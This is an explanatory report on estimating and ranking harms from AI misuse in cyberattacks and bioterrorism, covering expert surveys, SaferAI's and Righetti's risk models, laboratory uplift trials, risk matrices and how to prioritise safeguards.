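MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's summary for general readers, leads with the finding that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If those risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9^18 = 85%

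That is equivalent to a chance of almost one in three each year. Anyone who finds 85% too high would have to lower some of the individual estimates or explain how the risks overlap.

The estimates overlap, partly because the categories do. Saeri and colleagues observe that an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would plausibly belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Competitive dynamics and governance failure are more causes of harm than kinds of harm. If a company rushed out an unsafe model and an attacker used it to kill a million people, the disaster could count under four categories.

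The risks also share causes. Suppose there is a 25% chance that AI advances very fast. If it does, each of the 18 risks has a 37% chance of causing a catastrophe, and otherwise each has a 1% chance. Every risk still has a 10% chance overall. But if the risks are independent within each of the two futures, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 37%, compared with 85% if they are fully independent. Saeri and colleagues warn that catastrophes are probably correlated and that they did not ask for the joint probability. Readers can't work it out from the averages, since different experts rated different risks.

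Because the 18 categories overlap, an evaluator should not add up their expected harms. The same check of total rates against the historical record is worth running on any event set whose rates come from experts. If the rates of all disasters above $100 billion add up to 0.2 a year, there was only a 14% chance of seeing none in the past ten years. If there were none, the rates are probably too high, unless recent changes in technology have made such disasters more likely. If the rates apply only to the last three years, the chance of seeing none rises to 55%, so their absence is hardly surprising.

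### A survey on biological risk

*Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong track records about the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and fell back to 0.4% if developers and DNA suppliers also adopted certain safeguards. Most participants expected models to reach that level only after 2030, but one had done so in tests by April 2025.

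An annual risk of 0.3% comes to about 1.5% over five years, and an annual risk of 1.5% comes to about 7%. Both are well below the Delphi panel's 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. The estimates need not conflict, because the panel's category also included cyberattacks and counted financial losses. The institute's question is more useful for a ranking because it covers one domain and one kind of harm under a stated condition.

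A 0.3% annual chance of an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people doesn't specify how many people it would kill. If every such epidemic killed just over 100,000, expected deaths would be about 300 a year. If death tolls followed the historical tail for epidemics, capped at the world's population, the mean would be about 19 million, and expected deaths would be about 57,000 a year. Asking the same specialists for the chance of 1 million and 100 million deaths would narrow that range more than refining the 0.3% estimate would.

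## Estimating how much AI adds to cyber and biological risk

Measuring the harm AI adds requires two estimates of the same attack, one for attackers without useful AI and one for attackers with it. The difference is AI's uplift, which is how much it increases attempts, success or damage. Researchers have published detailed estimates for cyberattack and for one form of biological attack, but they treated the worst outcomes so differently that the two totals can't be ranked together without adjustment.

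### Four factors, each estimated twice

The usual model multiplies four factors:

annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In this invented example, AI improves each factor modestly.

| | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 130 | 30% |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 4 | 5 | 25% |
| Chance of success | 5% | 7% | 40% |
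| Damage per success | $2 million | $2.5 million | 25% |
| Expected annual harm | $40 million | $114 million | 184% |

No factor rises by more than 40%, but the harm nearly triples. Small gains at each step of an attack also multiply into a larger gain in the overall chance of success. If an attack takes ten steps, raising the chance of completing each one from 80% to 88% raises the overall chance of success from 11% to 28%.

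Multiplying the average uplifts underestimates the increase in harm if the uplifts rise and fall together. Suppose there is an even chance that AI doubles all four factors or changes none of them. Harm is then either 16 times as high or unchanged, which averages to 8.5 times as high. Multiplying the four average uplifts of 1.5 gives only about 5.1.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, apply a three-factor version to catastrophic terrorism. They judge that AI-assisted planning will probably raise both the number of attempts and their success rate, and that it may also raise severity, though physical obstacles limit this. They stress that they are judging only the direction of each change, not its size. Ranking threats requires knowing the size, because raising all three factors by 5% adds 16% to the harm, while doubling them multiplies it by eight.

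### SaferAI's nine cyber models

SaferAI quantified all four factors in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (December 2025), using a six-step method.

1. Choose scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a method. The nine scenarios range from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states.
2. Split each scenario into the four factors. The chance of success is the product of up to 14 stages from a standard catalogue of intruders' tactics, and the attacker must succeed at every stage included.
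3. Estimate each factor without AI, using incident data and case studies. One specialist reviews each model.
4. Choose indicators of AI capability. SaferAI considered about two dozen benchmarks and kept two. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench of 40 flaws found in real software.
5. Estimate each factor again, supposing that attackers have an AI model able to solve a given benchmark task and all the easier ones.
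6. Fit a distribution to each answer and combine them by simulation. Each simulated run takes all its values from one expert, so someone who expects a large uplift in one factor keeps that outlook for the others.

The fifth step takes a lot of work. SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. They covered only one scenario, ransomware against small companies, and each had to make 50 estimates in each of two rounds. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI prompted Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists. A human specialist then checked the model's answers for implausible values.

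With the best AI then available, estimated harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios. This is weak evidence about how widely AI helps attackers, because SaferAI picked only scenarios where it expected a noticeable uplift. No single factor drove the increases across the models. Phishing showed the largest uplift, but neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so the simulated experts had to infer that ability from puzzles about code.

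The benchmark scores date from October 2025, when the best AI models solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. By April 2026, two AI models had completed the 32-step network attack. SaferAI also estimated harm for an AI model that could solve every task in both benchmarks, and those estimates were much higher. An evaluator using the risk models now should probably start from the higher estimates.

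Two simplifications make the estimates too high. SaferAI assumed that attackers had unrestricted access to the AI, and it left out defenders' responses. The access assumption is easy to correct. If AI would raise the harm in a scenario from $1 billion to $3 billion, but only 40% of attackers can get past the safeguards, the harm would be $1.8 billion.

### Damage without a tail

The treatment of damage could make the estimates too low. SaferAI described damage per attack with a PERT distribution, a curve with fixed ends and this mean:

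mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the lowest value is $0.1 million, the most likely $1 million and the highest $20 million, the mean is $4 million, and no simulation can produce a value above $20 million. But SaferAI expects damage to be heavy-tailed, and suggests modelling the tail separately in future instead of relying on experts to account for it when they estimate the mean.

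Leaving out the tail can change how domains rank. Suppose 1,000 cyberattacks succeed each year and, with the tail left out, cause mean damage of $4 million, for a total of $4 billion. If one attack in 20,000 costs $200 billion, including it adds $10 million to the mean and raises the total to $14 billion. A biological domain with an expected harm of $10 billion, calculated from the heavy-tailed record of epidemics, would rank above cyberattacks if their tail is left out and below them if it is included.

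The simulated experts introduced a second distortion. In the one scenario that people also assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. Three of the four factors are quantities, and if all three were 70% too low, the product would be 97% too low. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total harm were in some cases more than ten times as large, and they were more skewed towards extreme outcomes. A ranking that used simulated experts for cyber risk and people for biological risk would therefore tend to place cyberattacks too low.

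In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, estimated harm fell when attackers had AI. This was partly because the simulated experts thought the AI of the time would slow or mislead skilled attackers, and partly because their ranges with AI were narrower and more symmetric than the baseline ranges. If an expert in the example above raises the most likely damage from $1 million to $1.5 million but gives a range of $0.5 million to $5 million, the mean falls from $4 million to $1.9 million, even though the expert thinks a typical attack has become 50% worse.

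SaferAI advises against using the exact figures for decisions but considers them useful for relative comparisons, such as setting priorities. The narrowed ranges make those comparisons less reliable too, because the narrowing affects some scenarios much more than others. A simple safeguard is to ask experts how many times larger the damage would be with AI, then apply that multiplier to the whole baseline distribution. The range then narrows only if an expert deliberately says it should.

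### Righetti's model of biological attack

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives the most detailed public estimate for biology. It counts attacks by one to five people acting on their own that cause an epidemic killing more than 10,000 people. The model excludes states, larger groups and biological agents that do not spread from person to person, so its result is a lower bound for biology as a whole.

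The model multiplies six factors: the number of people with the relevant education and money, the share who could do the laboratory work, the share of those who could also manage the practical side without being stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths the epidemic causes. Righetti estimates the first four separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with science or engineering degrees, and everyone else.

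Righetti uses historical cases to estimate what share of science graduates would attempt a biological attack. A database lists 13 instances of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024. Righetti judges that in about two of them, a science graduate might have chosen an epidemic agent if one had been within reach, which gives roughly 0.01 attempts per million graduates a year. For comparison, attempts to assassinate American presidents give a rate ten times as high. Righetti chooses 0.03 for graduates, near the geometric mean of the two rates, with a 90% interval from 0.003 to 0.3. Past plots also suggest that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the required effort doubles. By that rule, cutting a year's work to three months would quadruple the number who finish, even if AI made nobody more skilful.

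For other factors, Righetti drew on interviews and on the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of specialists and forecasters. The model then estimates what would happen if AI reached a specified level of capability. At that level, an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates could make a virus as complex as influenza, and AI could help them produce attack plans that a panel of security experts rated satisfactory. The figures below assume no new safeguards, with 90% intervals in brackets.

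| | Without the gain | With the gain |
|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out the work | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Annual chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

The number of capable people rises 11-fold, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold. This is mainly because most of the newly capable people are graduates, whom Righetti considers less likely to attempt an attack than biologists with doctorates. The additional 12,000 deaths a year, valued at $8.75 million each, come to about $100 billion, a fifth of GovAI's central estimate for all cybercrime.

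Much of the increase depends on how the factors interact. Righetti assumes that more graduates would try if the laboratory work were easier, and doubles their rate of attempts to one in a million. The median stays below 10,000 deaths a year when only the graduates' laboratory success rises, to 10%, and below 33,000 when only their rate of attempts rises. It exceeds 100,000 when both rise.

Six specialists and five forecasters reviewed a draft and entered their own values. With AI, their median estimate of the chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and their median estimate of deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 a year. The specialists' median estimate of deaths rose less, from 5,000 to 7,000 a year. The reviewers had seen Righetti's figures first, which probably pulled their estimates toward those figures. Even so, the specialists' estimates imply about $18 billion in added harm, less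 than a fifth of Righetti's estimate.

### Varying the deaths per epidemic

Dividing the 12,000 added deaths by the 0.85-percentage-point rise in the annual chance of an epidemic gives 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Righetti's model uses a mean of 2.5 million, with a 90% interval from 0.1 million to 10 million. The figures differ because the headline results are medians of the simulations, whose distribution is skewed so that the median is below the mean.

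Calculating expected harm requires the mean. If the uncertainty in each scenario is roughly lognormal, the published intervals imply means of about 8,000 deaths a year without the gain and 58,000 with it, a difference of about 50,000 deaths, or $435 billion, a year. Ranking threats by medians leaves out most of the harm that comes from the possibility that the risk is much higher than the central estimate.

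The next table holds the rise in probability at 0.85 points and varies only the deaths per epidemic.

| Mean deaths per epidemic | Where the figure comes from | Added deaths per year | Value at $8.75 million per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | Lowest source, without events above 100 million deaths | 3,400 | $30 billion |
| 1.1 million | Highest source, without those events | 9,400 | $82 billion |
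| 1.4 million | Implied by the headline figures | 11,900 | $104 billion |
| 2.5 million | Righetti's own mean | 21,300 | $186 billion |
| 4.5 million | Highest source, with the largest events | 38,300 | $335 billion |
| 20 million | A separate review of influenza pandemics | 170,000 | $1.5 trillion |

The sources that Righetti compares mostly give averages between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, and much of each average comes from a small chance of an epidemic that kills more than 100 million people. A power law with the tail index of 0.62 that Cirillo and Taleb estimated has a similar mean, about 4.5 million deaths, if it starts at 10,000 deaths and is capped at the world's population.

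The ranking depends on where in this range the true value falls. Added biological harm exceeds the $67.9 billion a year that Anterola and colleagues estimated for cyberattack if the average epidemic kills more than about 0.9 million people. The comparison also assumes that AI has delivered the full biological gain. An evaluator who thinks there is a 30% chance that it has, and counts no harm from smaller gains, would reduce the $104 billion in the table to $31 billion.

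### What trials of biological uplift have found

Whether AI gives novices that much help has been disputed since 2023. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the early studies and found little evidence that it does. The first study reported that chatbots helped students plan an attack, but it had no comparison group using only the internet. Later studies by RAND, with 45 participants, and OpenAI, with 100, included such a group, and neither found a statistically significant benefit. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but did not give enough detail to judge its significance.

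Peppin and colleagues also argued that information is only one link in a chain that also includes laboratory skill, materials and release, and they called for analysis of the whole chain. Righetti's model is one such analysis. However, Peppin and colleagues' conclusion that AI posed no immediate risk applied to models from 2024 and earlier. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026).

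Studies of computer-based tasks now show large gains from AI. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The AI models alone often did better than the novices they were helping, so people more practised at using them might gain more.

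Hands-on work gave a different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) is the largest public randomized trial of AI help in this kind of laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted tasks that together represent the process of making a virus. Four of the 77 novices with both AI models and the internet completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

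Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the organization that ran the trial, reports a positive but not statistically significant trend across most of the individual steps. Because so few people finished, a rough 95% interval for the effect of AI runs from 10 percentage points worse to 7 points better. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not deliver Righetti's 10-point gain, but it provides little evidence about smaller gains that would still matter. Righetti puts the graduates' starting rate at about 1%, so a rise to 4% would quadruple the number of capable graduates, and a trial of this size would probably miss it.

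How long the poor result remains relevant depends on its cause. If novices failed for lack of manual skill and practical judgement, often called tacit knowledge, better chatbots might not help much. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines transcripts of the participants' conversations with AI and finds that the models often gave wrong advice. It also shows that 2026 models give more accurate advice. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. This argument is based on the professional experience of scientists at the biosecurity organization SecureBio, not on a trial.

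These findings weaken the sceptical reading but do not overturn it. The null result comes from models that are more than a year old, and one identified cause of it is shrinking. But more accurate advice does not necessarily lead more people to finish the work, and only another laboratory trial can measure whether it does. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) describes a review of how far biosecurity test results are from an estimate of real-world risk. Until there is a new trial, an evaluator should give some weight to a gain near zero and some to one as large as Righetti's, and state both weights.

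### Retries, other routes and missing steps

Both models multiply a chain of probabilities. The result can be wrong even when each probability is right, for example if the calculation leaves out retries. If an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, an attacker who gets one try per step succeeds about 3% of the time. Allowing three tries per step raises that to about 51%, assuming the results are independent and failure carries no penalty.

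AI can raise the risk just by making it easier for attackers to try again. SaferAI's capability indicator is the hardest benchmark task that a model completes in a single attempt. It does not directly measure the effect of easier retries, so the experts had to account for that themselves.

A chain also understates the risk if it treats all attackers as average. Suppose half of them have a 90% chance at each of the five steps and half have a 10% chance. The average is 50% per step, which multiplies to about 3% over five steps, but about 30% of attacks succeed, almost all by the skilled half. SaferAI reduces this error by asking for the chance of each step given success at the one before, and Righetti reduces it by separating people according to their education.

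Alternative routes raise attackers' overall chance of success, but they can reduce how much AI adds to it. If AI improves one route's chance of success from 2% to 10%, a risk model containing only that route shows a fivefold uplift. But if attackers already had another route that worked 9% of the time, and they choose the better one, AI raises their chance of success only from 9% to 10%. SaferAI's models include a single route for each scenario, so their estimates can be too high or too low.

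Leaving out a step that an attack requires makes the estimate too high. If the five-step attack also needs a sixth step that works one time in five, its chance of success falls from 3% to 0.6%. If AI doesn't affect that step, the added harm in dollars or deaths, which determines the ranking, also falls by 80%, while the ratio of harm with AI to harm without it stays the same.

Murray and colleagues suggest checking such models against observed events. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly damage stays the same, its builders should review it. That test could expose a very large error in a cyber model, but it has little power in biology because a decade without an epidemic of this kind is likely at either of Righetti's rates. The chance is 90% at the higher rate of 1.0% a year and 98.5% at the lower rate.

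## Turning loss estimates into priorities for mitigation

Once an evaluator has a loss estimate for each domain, they must still choose which feature of the losses to rank by and which safeguards to buy. Either choice can change the order of priorities, as an example with three domains shows.

### Three domains and four measures

In domain A, everyday cybercrime, AI adds $100 billion of harm a year, assuming a 20% rise on GovAI's central estimate. In domain B, a biological attack starts an epidemic. Righetti's model implies that AI adds 0.85 percentage points to the annual chance of this happening, and that the epidemic would cost about $12 trillion. Domain C, attacks on infrastructure, is hypothetical. It has 0.2 attacks a year, and losses follow a pure power law with a minimum of $10 billion and a tail index of 1.4.

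| Measure | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected annual harm | $100 billion | $102 billion | $7 billion | A and B level, then C |
| 1-in-100-year loss | $100 billion | Zero | $85 billion | A, C, B |
| 1-in-200-year loss | $100 billion | $12 trillion | $139 billion | B, C, A |
| Tail value at risk, worst 1% of years | $100 billion | $10.2 trillion | $297 billion | B, C, A |

In domain C, attacks that cost more than *x* billion dollars occur 0.2 × (10/*x*)^1.4 times a year. That rate is 1% when *x* is 10 × 20^(1/1.4), so C's 1-in-100-year loss is $85 billion. B's epidemic has an annual chance between 0.5% and 1%, so it accounts for all of B's 1-in-200-year loss but none of its 1-in-100-year loss. The epidemic occurs in 85% of B's worst 1% of years, so the mean loss in those years is $10.2 trillion. Counting only the largest attack in each year, C's attacks above $85 billion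 have a mean loss of $297 billion, 3.5 times that threshold.

The $2 billion difference between A and B is too small to justify ranking one above the other, given the uncertainty in the estimates. Righetti gives a 90% interval of $10 billion to $1 trillion for the added biological harm, and a 20% rise on GovAI's range for cybercrime would add between $20 billion and $200 billion.

Return-period losses are a poor basis for ranking. If B's added chance of an epidemic were 1.01% instead of 0.99%, its 1-in-100-year loss would jump from zero to $12 trillion, and nobody can estimate that chance so precisely. These measures also don't reflect how much worse losses beyond the chosen return period could be.

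Tail value at risk has neither fault, but it counts only harm in the worst years. If A's harm doubled to $200 billion a year, A would still rank last on this measure, even though its expected harm would be almost twice B's. The measure suits an organization that one bad year could ruin, such as an insurer.

A public body concerned with total harm over many years has less need of tail value at risk. Economists often allow for aversion to large losses by counting the loss of a share *f* of consumption as *f*/(1 − *f*). B's $12 trillion loss is roughly a tenth of a year's world output, so this rule raises its weight by about 11% and its expected annual harm to about $113 billion. For losses of that size, expected annual harm is a reasonable main measure, with tail value at risk reported beside it.

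### What a risk matrix does to the three domains

Many organizations instead rank risks on a matrix, scoring likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) describes a prominent example. Its likelihood bands are below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. The register assesses likelihood over two years for malicious risks and five years for others, because malicious threats change faster. An epidemic with an annual chance of 0.3% would therefore score 2 for likelihood if someone deliberately released the pathogen and 3 if it arose naturally.

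The next table uses those likelihood bands and invented impact bands, in which level 4 runs from $10 billion to $100 billion and level 5 covers everything above that. The last column shows the likelihood score multiplied by the impact score, a calculation many organizations use.

| Domain and how the evaluator describes it | Chance in two years | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
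| A, total harm over a year | 100% | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| A, one typical theft | 100% | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| B, an epidemic | 1.7% | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| C, a typical attack | 33% | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| C, an attack above $100 billion | 1.6% | 3 | 5 | 15 |

A can rank first or last, depending on whether the evaluator describes a year of crime or a single theft. C ties with B or ranks above it, although B's expected harm is about 15 times as large. Adding the scores would make more sense than multiplying them, because each likelihood band is about five times the previous one and each impact band is ten times the previous one. But C's typical attack would still score 9 to B's 8, because the top impact band has no upper limit, so a $12 trillion loss gets the same impact score as a $100 billion loss.

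A might not appear on the British matrix. The UK Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) explains that the government removed serious and organized crime from the register because it is a chronic risk, which does continuous damage rather than causing a sudden emergency. According to the same page, serious and organized crime costs the UK at least £37 billion a year.

In a general critique of risk matrices published in 2008, Louis Anthony Cox showed that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously order only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps fewer than 10%. It can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, as it does here to B and C's largest attacks. When frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can do worse than chance.

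A risk matrix with only two levels on each axis can rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose chance and loss each run from 0 to 1, "high" means above 0.5, and the two always add up to 0.75. A risk with a chance of 0.4 and a loss of 0.35 scores low on both, and its expected loss is 0.14. A risk with a chance of 0.6 and a loss of 0.15 scores high on chance, so the matrix ranks it above the first, but its expected loss is only 0.09. The matrix makes the same mistake whenever it compares a risk that has one high score with a risk that has none. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* points out that this relationship between chance and loss, with the least likely events doing the most harm, is common in terrorism assessments.

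The British register has a different purpose: emergency planning. Its matrix helps planners compare plausible worst cases and decide what responders need, which it can do without measuring expected harm. Its scores are not designed for dividing up a budget.

### Ranking safeguards instead of domains

A domain with large losses should not get the most money if no affordable measure would reduce them. Suppose $1 billion a year would remove 5% of the losses from A, 2% of those from B or 50% of those from C (these percentages are invented).

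| Safeguard for | Share of harm removed | Harm averted per year | Averted per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | $5 billion | $5.00 |
| B | 2% | $2 billion | $2.00 |
| C | 50% | $3.5 billion | $3.50 |

C's safeguard now comes second, though C has only 7% of the expected harm of either other domain. The ranking still depends on the measure, and under tail value at risk the order becomes B, C, A. B's safeguard reduces tail value at risk by about $204 billion. C's halves the number of attacks, which reduces it by about $116 billion, from $297 billion to $181 billion. A's reduces it by only $5 billion.

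Each further billion dollars spent in a domain usually averts less harm than the one before. If it averts half as much, the best split of a $4 billion budget is $2 billion on A and $1 billion each on B and C, which averts $13 billion in harm a year. Spending it all on A would avert $9.4 billion. The rule is to put each new dollar where it averts the most harm, which often means spending in several domains even though one ranks first.

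When harms are heavy-tailed, an evaluator needs to know which attacks a safeguard stops, as well as how many, to estimate the harm it averts. Suppose C's safeguard stops half the attacks, but only the less harmful half, because the most capable attackers get round it. It then averts 18% of the harm, or $1.3 billion a year, which is less than B's safeguard averts.

Saeri and colleagues' expert survey shows that the ranking of risks can change when mitigation is considered. Competitive dynamics and false information were among the five most severe risks when experts assumed no new safeguards, but the estimated chance of catastrophe from each fell below 10% when they assumed practical precautions. Environmental harm and the combined category of inequality and unemployment were outside the top five, but their estimates stayed above 10% even with those precautions.

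An extra dollar spent on mitigation may also avert more harm where defences are thin. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), the source of the figure for A, observes that large firms and rich countries do most of the world's spending on cybersecurity. Small businesses, hospitals and poorer countries may gain less from AI-based defence.

### Safeguards that serve several domains

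Ranking safeguards one domain at a time can miss good ones that reduce losses in several domains. Suppose closer checks on who is using a model would remove 2% of the losses from A, 1% from B and 10% from C for the same $1 billion. The checks would be a poor choice for any single domain, but across all three they would avert about $3.7 billion a year, more than the dedicated safeguard for B or C.

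The British government takes a similar approach to recovery. It prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as the loss of essential services, and maintains stockpiles and expert response teams for use in any emergency. A hospital's backup generators help whether an attacker, a storm or a software fault cuts the power.

Counting those wider benefits for every mitigation can change the ranking. The UK Government puts the chance of a catastrophic natural pandemic at 5–25% over five years, or roughly 1–6% a year. If natural pandemics as costly as B's occurred at 2% a year, a stockpile that cut the harm from any pandemic by 2% would avert about $6.8 billion a year instead of $2 billion. But a fraud defence that works on all cybercrime, with or without AI, would also avert 5% of the existing $500 billion, or another $25 billion. A developer's filter on its own model's answers would provide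 neither of these extra benefits.

Safeguards can also overlap. If one filter averts $5 billion in losses and another averts $4.5 billion, but they mostly block the same attacks, the two together might avert only $5.5 billion. Adding a safeguard that averts $2 billion by stopping different attacks would be better than adding the second filter, even though it ranks last by individual savings.

*What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) identifies a related problem when the benefits of safeguards are uncertain and correlated. Suppose a buyer can choose two of three safeguards. The first two each avert $10 billion if attackers keep using hosted models and nothing if they switch to open-weight ones, and both outcomes are equally likely. The third averts $4 billion either way. A buyer following a priority list would pick the first two, which together avert $20 billion or nothing.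 Pairing one of them with the third averts $14 billion or $4 billion. This lowers the average from $10 billion to $9 billion but raises the worst case from nothing to $4 billion, a trade a cautious buyer would accept. Scoring each safeguard separately cannot capture this, because the value of one depends on what else the buyer has chosen.

### Harm that cannot be undone

Two safeguards may avert the same harm, but by next year it may be too late to add one of them. A bank that waits a year to add a fraud check suffers another year of losses but can still add it, whereas nobody can add a safeguard to every copy of a model once its weights are public. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* makes the same point about dangerous capabilities and malware put online.

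Suppose publishing a model's weights would bring $10 billion of benefits a year, with a 10% chance that the model also causes $60 billion of harm a year. Publishing now is worth $4 billion a year on average, or $40 billion over ten years. The developer could instead host the model for a year, with $8 billion of benefits and the same expected harm, and learn whether the harm is real. It would then publish the weights if the model proved safe and withdraw the model otherwise. The first year is worth $2 billion on average and the other nine $81 billion, for a total of $83 billion, about twice the value of publishing now.

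Most of the gain from waiting comes from being able to act on what the developer learns. If a year of hosting revealed nothing about the danger, waiting would only delay part of the benefits. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to adopt safeguards early when they will soon be impossible to add. It is a weaker reason to raise the harm estimate, because the value placed on each life already accounts for death being irreversible.

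### Paying for information first

Sometimes the best first purchase is a study. In the table, B's safeguard removes 2% of the harm on average. Suppose that average hides a 20% chance that it removes 10%, averting $10.2 billion, and an 80% chance that it does nothing. Without further evidence, the buyer should choose A's safeguard and avert $5 billion. If a study could settle the question first, the buyer would switch to B one time in five, and the expected saving would be

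0.2 × 10.2 + 0.8 × 5 = $6.04 billion a year

The information is worth about $1 billion a year, far more than most studies cost. If B's safeguard could remove at most 4%, the information would be worth nothing to this decision, because the buyer would choose A whatever the study found. But a buyer who spends nothing for a year while the study runs gives up $5 billion of savings, which would take about five years to earn back. Funding A's safeguard now and running the study at the same time avoids most of that loss.

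For A, one input that deserves checking is the share of cybercrime covered by the survey behind the loss estimate. *Global Cybercrime Damages* bases its estimate of individuals' losses on a 2020 survey about six kinds of crime and assumes that these make up about 30% of cybercrime against individuals, which gives roughly $200 billion a year worldwide. By 2024 their share in FBI complaints had fallen to 14%, which would raise the estimate to about $440 billion. A broader survey could resolve much of this uncertainty. Lukosiute and colleagues also propose tracking signs of criminal use of AI, such as AI-written code in malware.

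For B, Righetti considers the evidence strongest on how many people have the relevant education and how deadly epidemics are, and weakest on how many people would attempt an attack and whether a pathogen available to them would spread. Expert reviews are cheap. Righetti's 11 reviewers received a total of $8,000 for about five hours of work each. But they worked from the same thin evidence, and some research that would improve the estimate could also help attackers, which is why Righetti withheld details on the pathogen question.

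A safeguard can be worth buying before these questions are settled. Specialists consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thought it was hard to set credible baselines for AI's biological uplift, but many were confident that meaningful risk reduction was already possible. A $100 million safeguard that would remove 2% of B's expected harm pays for itself even if that harm is only $5 billion a year, a twentieth of the estimate.

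### Demonstrated harm or possible catastrophe

The main dispute about priorities is whether spending should follow demonstrated harm. Those who think it should point to fraud, where investigators can trace victims' losses and banks can test which defences work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates harms that AI already causes from risks that have not materialized. It finds that some risks have clear evidence of harm and effective ways to address it, while for others both are uncertain.

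On this view, a speculative tail can justify anything. A scenario with a 1-in-10,000 annual chance and a $1,000 trillion loss has an expected annual harm of $100 billion, the same as A's. Nobody can test a probability that small, so an advocate can always assume a loss ten times larger. A July 2026 study by Matthew van der Merwe, summarized on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, considers a cyberattack that blacks out about 100 million Americans for a week, which would be 10,000 times more disruptive than any recorded cyberattack on a power grid. With C's tail index of 1.4, an event 10,000 times larger is about 400,000 times rarer, but nobody knows whether the same curve holds over so wide a range.

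The opposing view is that waiting for evidence guarantees neglect of the largest losses. At 0.85% a year, AI's added risk in B has an even chance of producing no epidemic for 81 years. If only demonstrated harms were funded, B would receive nothing until an epidemic occurred, and that epidemic would cost $12 trillion.

The two kinds of harm are also harder to separate than either side suggests. Cybercrime is well documented, but AI's contribution to it is not, so the $100 billion in A is partly a forecast. B has no attacks on record, but researchers can test some of the steps it requires, as they have in the laboratory trials of AI help. It is better to judge an estimate by whether some observation could lower it than by past losses. B's estimate would fall if repeated trials with current models found no benefit to novices. If no observation could lower the estimate for the $1,000 trillion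 scenario, that scenario deserves much less weight.

### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On modeling and interpreting the economics of catastrophic climate change*, gave a mathematical argument for focusing on extreme losses, known as the dismal theorem. If losing a share *f* of consumption counts as a loss of *f*/(1 − *f*), then losing 90% counts as 9, losing 99% as 99 and losing 99.9% as 999. If the 90% loss has a 1-in-1,000 chance and each further step in this series is ten times less likely, every step adds about 0.01 to the expected loss. The series never ends, so the total has no limit.

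Weitzman argued that the chances could fall even more slowly than this, because people have to estimate the parameters of the distribution of outcomes from limited data, and that uncertainty fattens the tail. The expected loss may then not settle on a finite number as knowledge improves, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis becomes much less useful.

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) agreed that the choice of distribution matters but found that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which are often not met. In the example above, if each step were 100 times less likely than the last, the total would be about 0.01. The total would also be finite if society put any finite value on avoiding its own end. Weitzman (2011) replied that he was much more committed to the simple ideas behind the theorem than to its formal details. The central idea is that the result depends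 on how fast probabilities fall compared with how fast damage rises. Joseph Stiglitz and Nicholas Stern, who think Nordhaus's climate models neglect extreme risk, told The Intercept that nobody should pretend to know the probabilities of the worst events.

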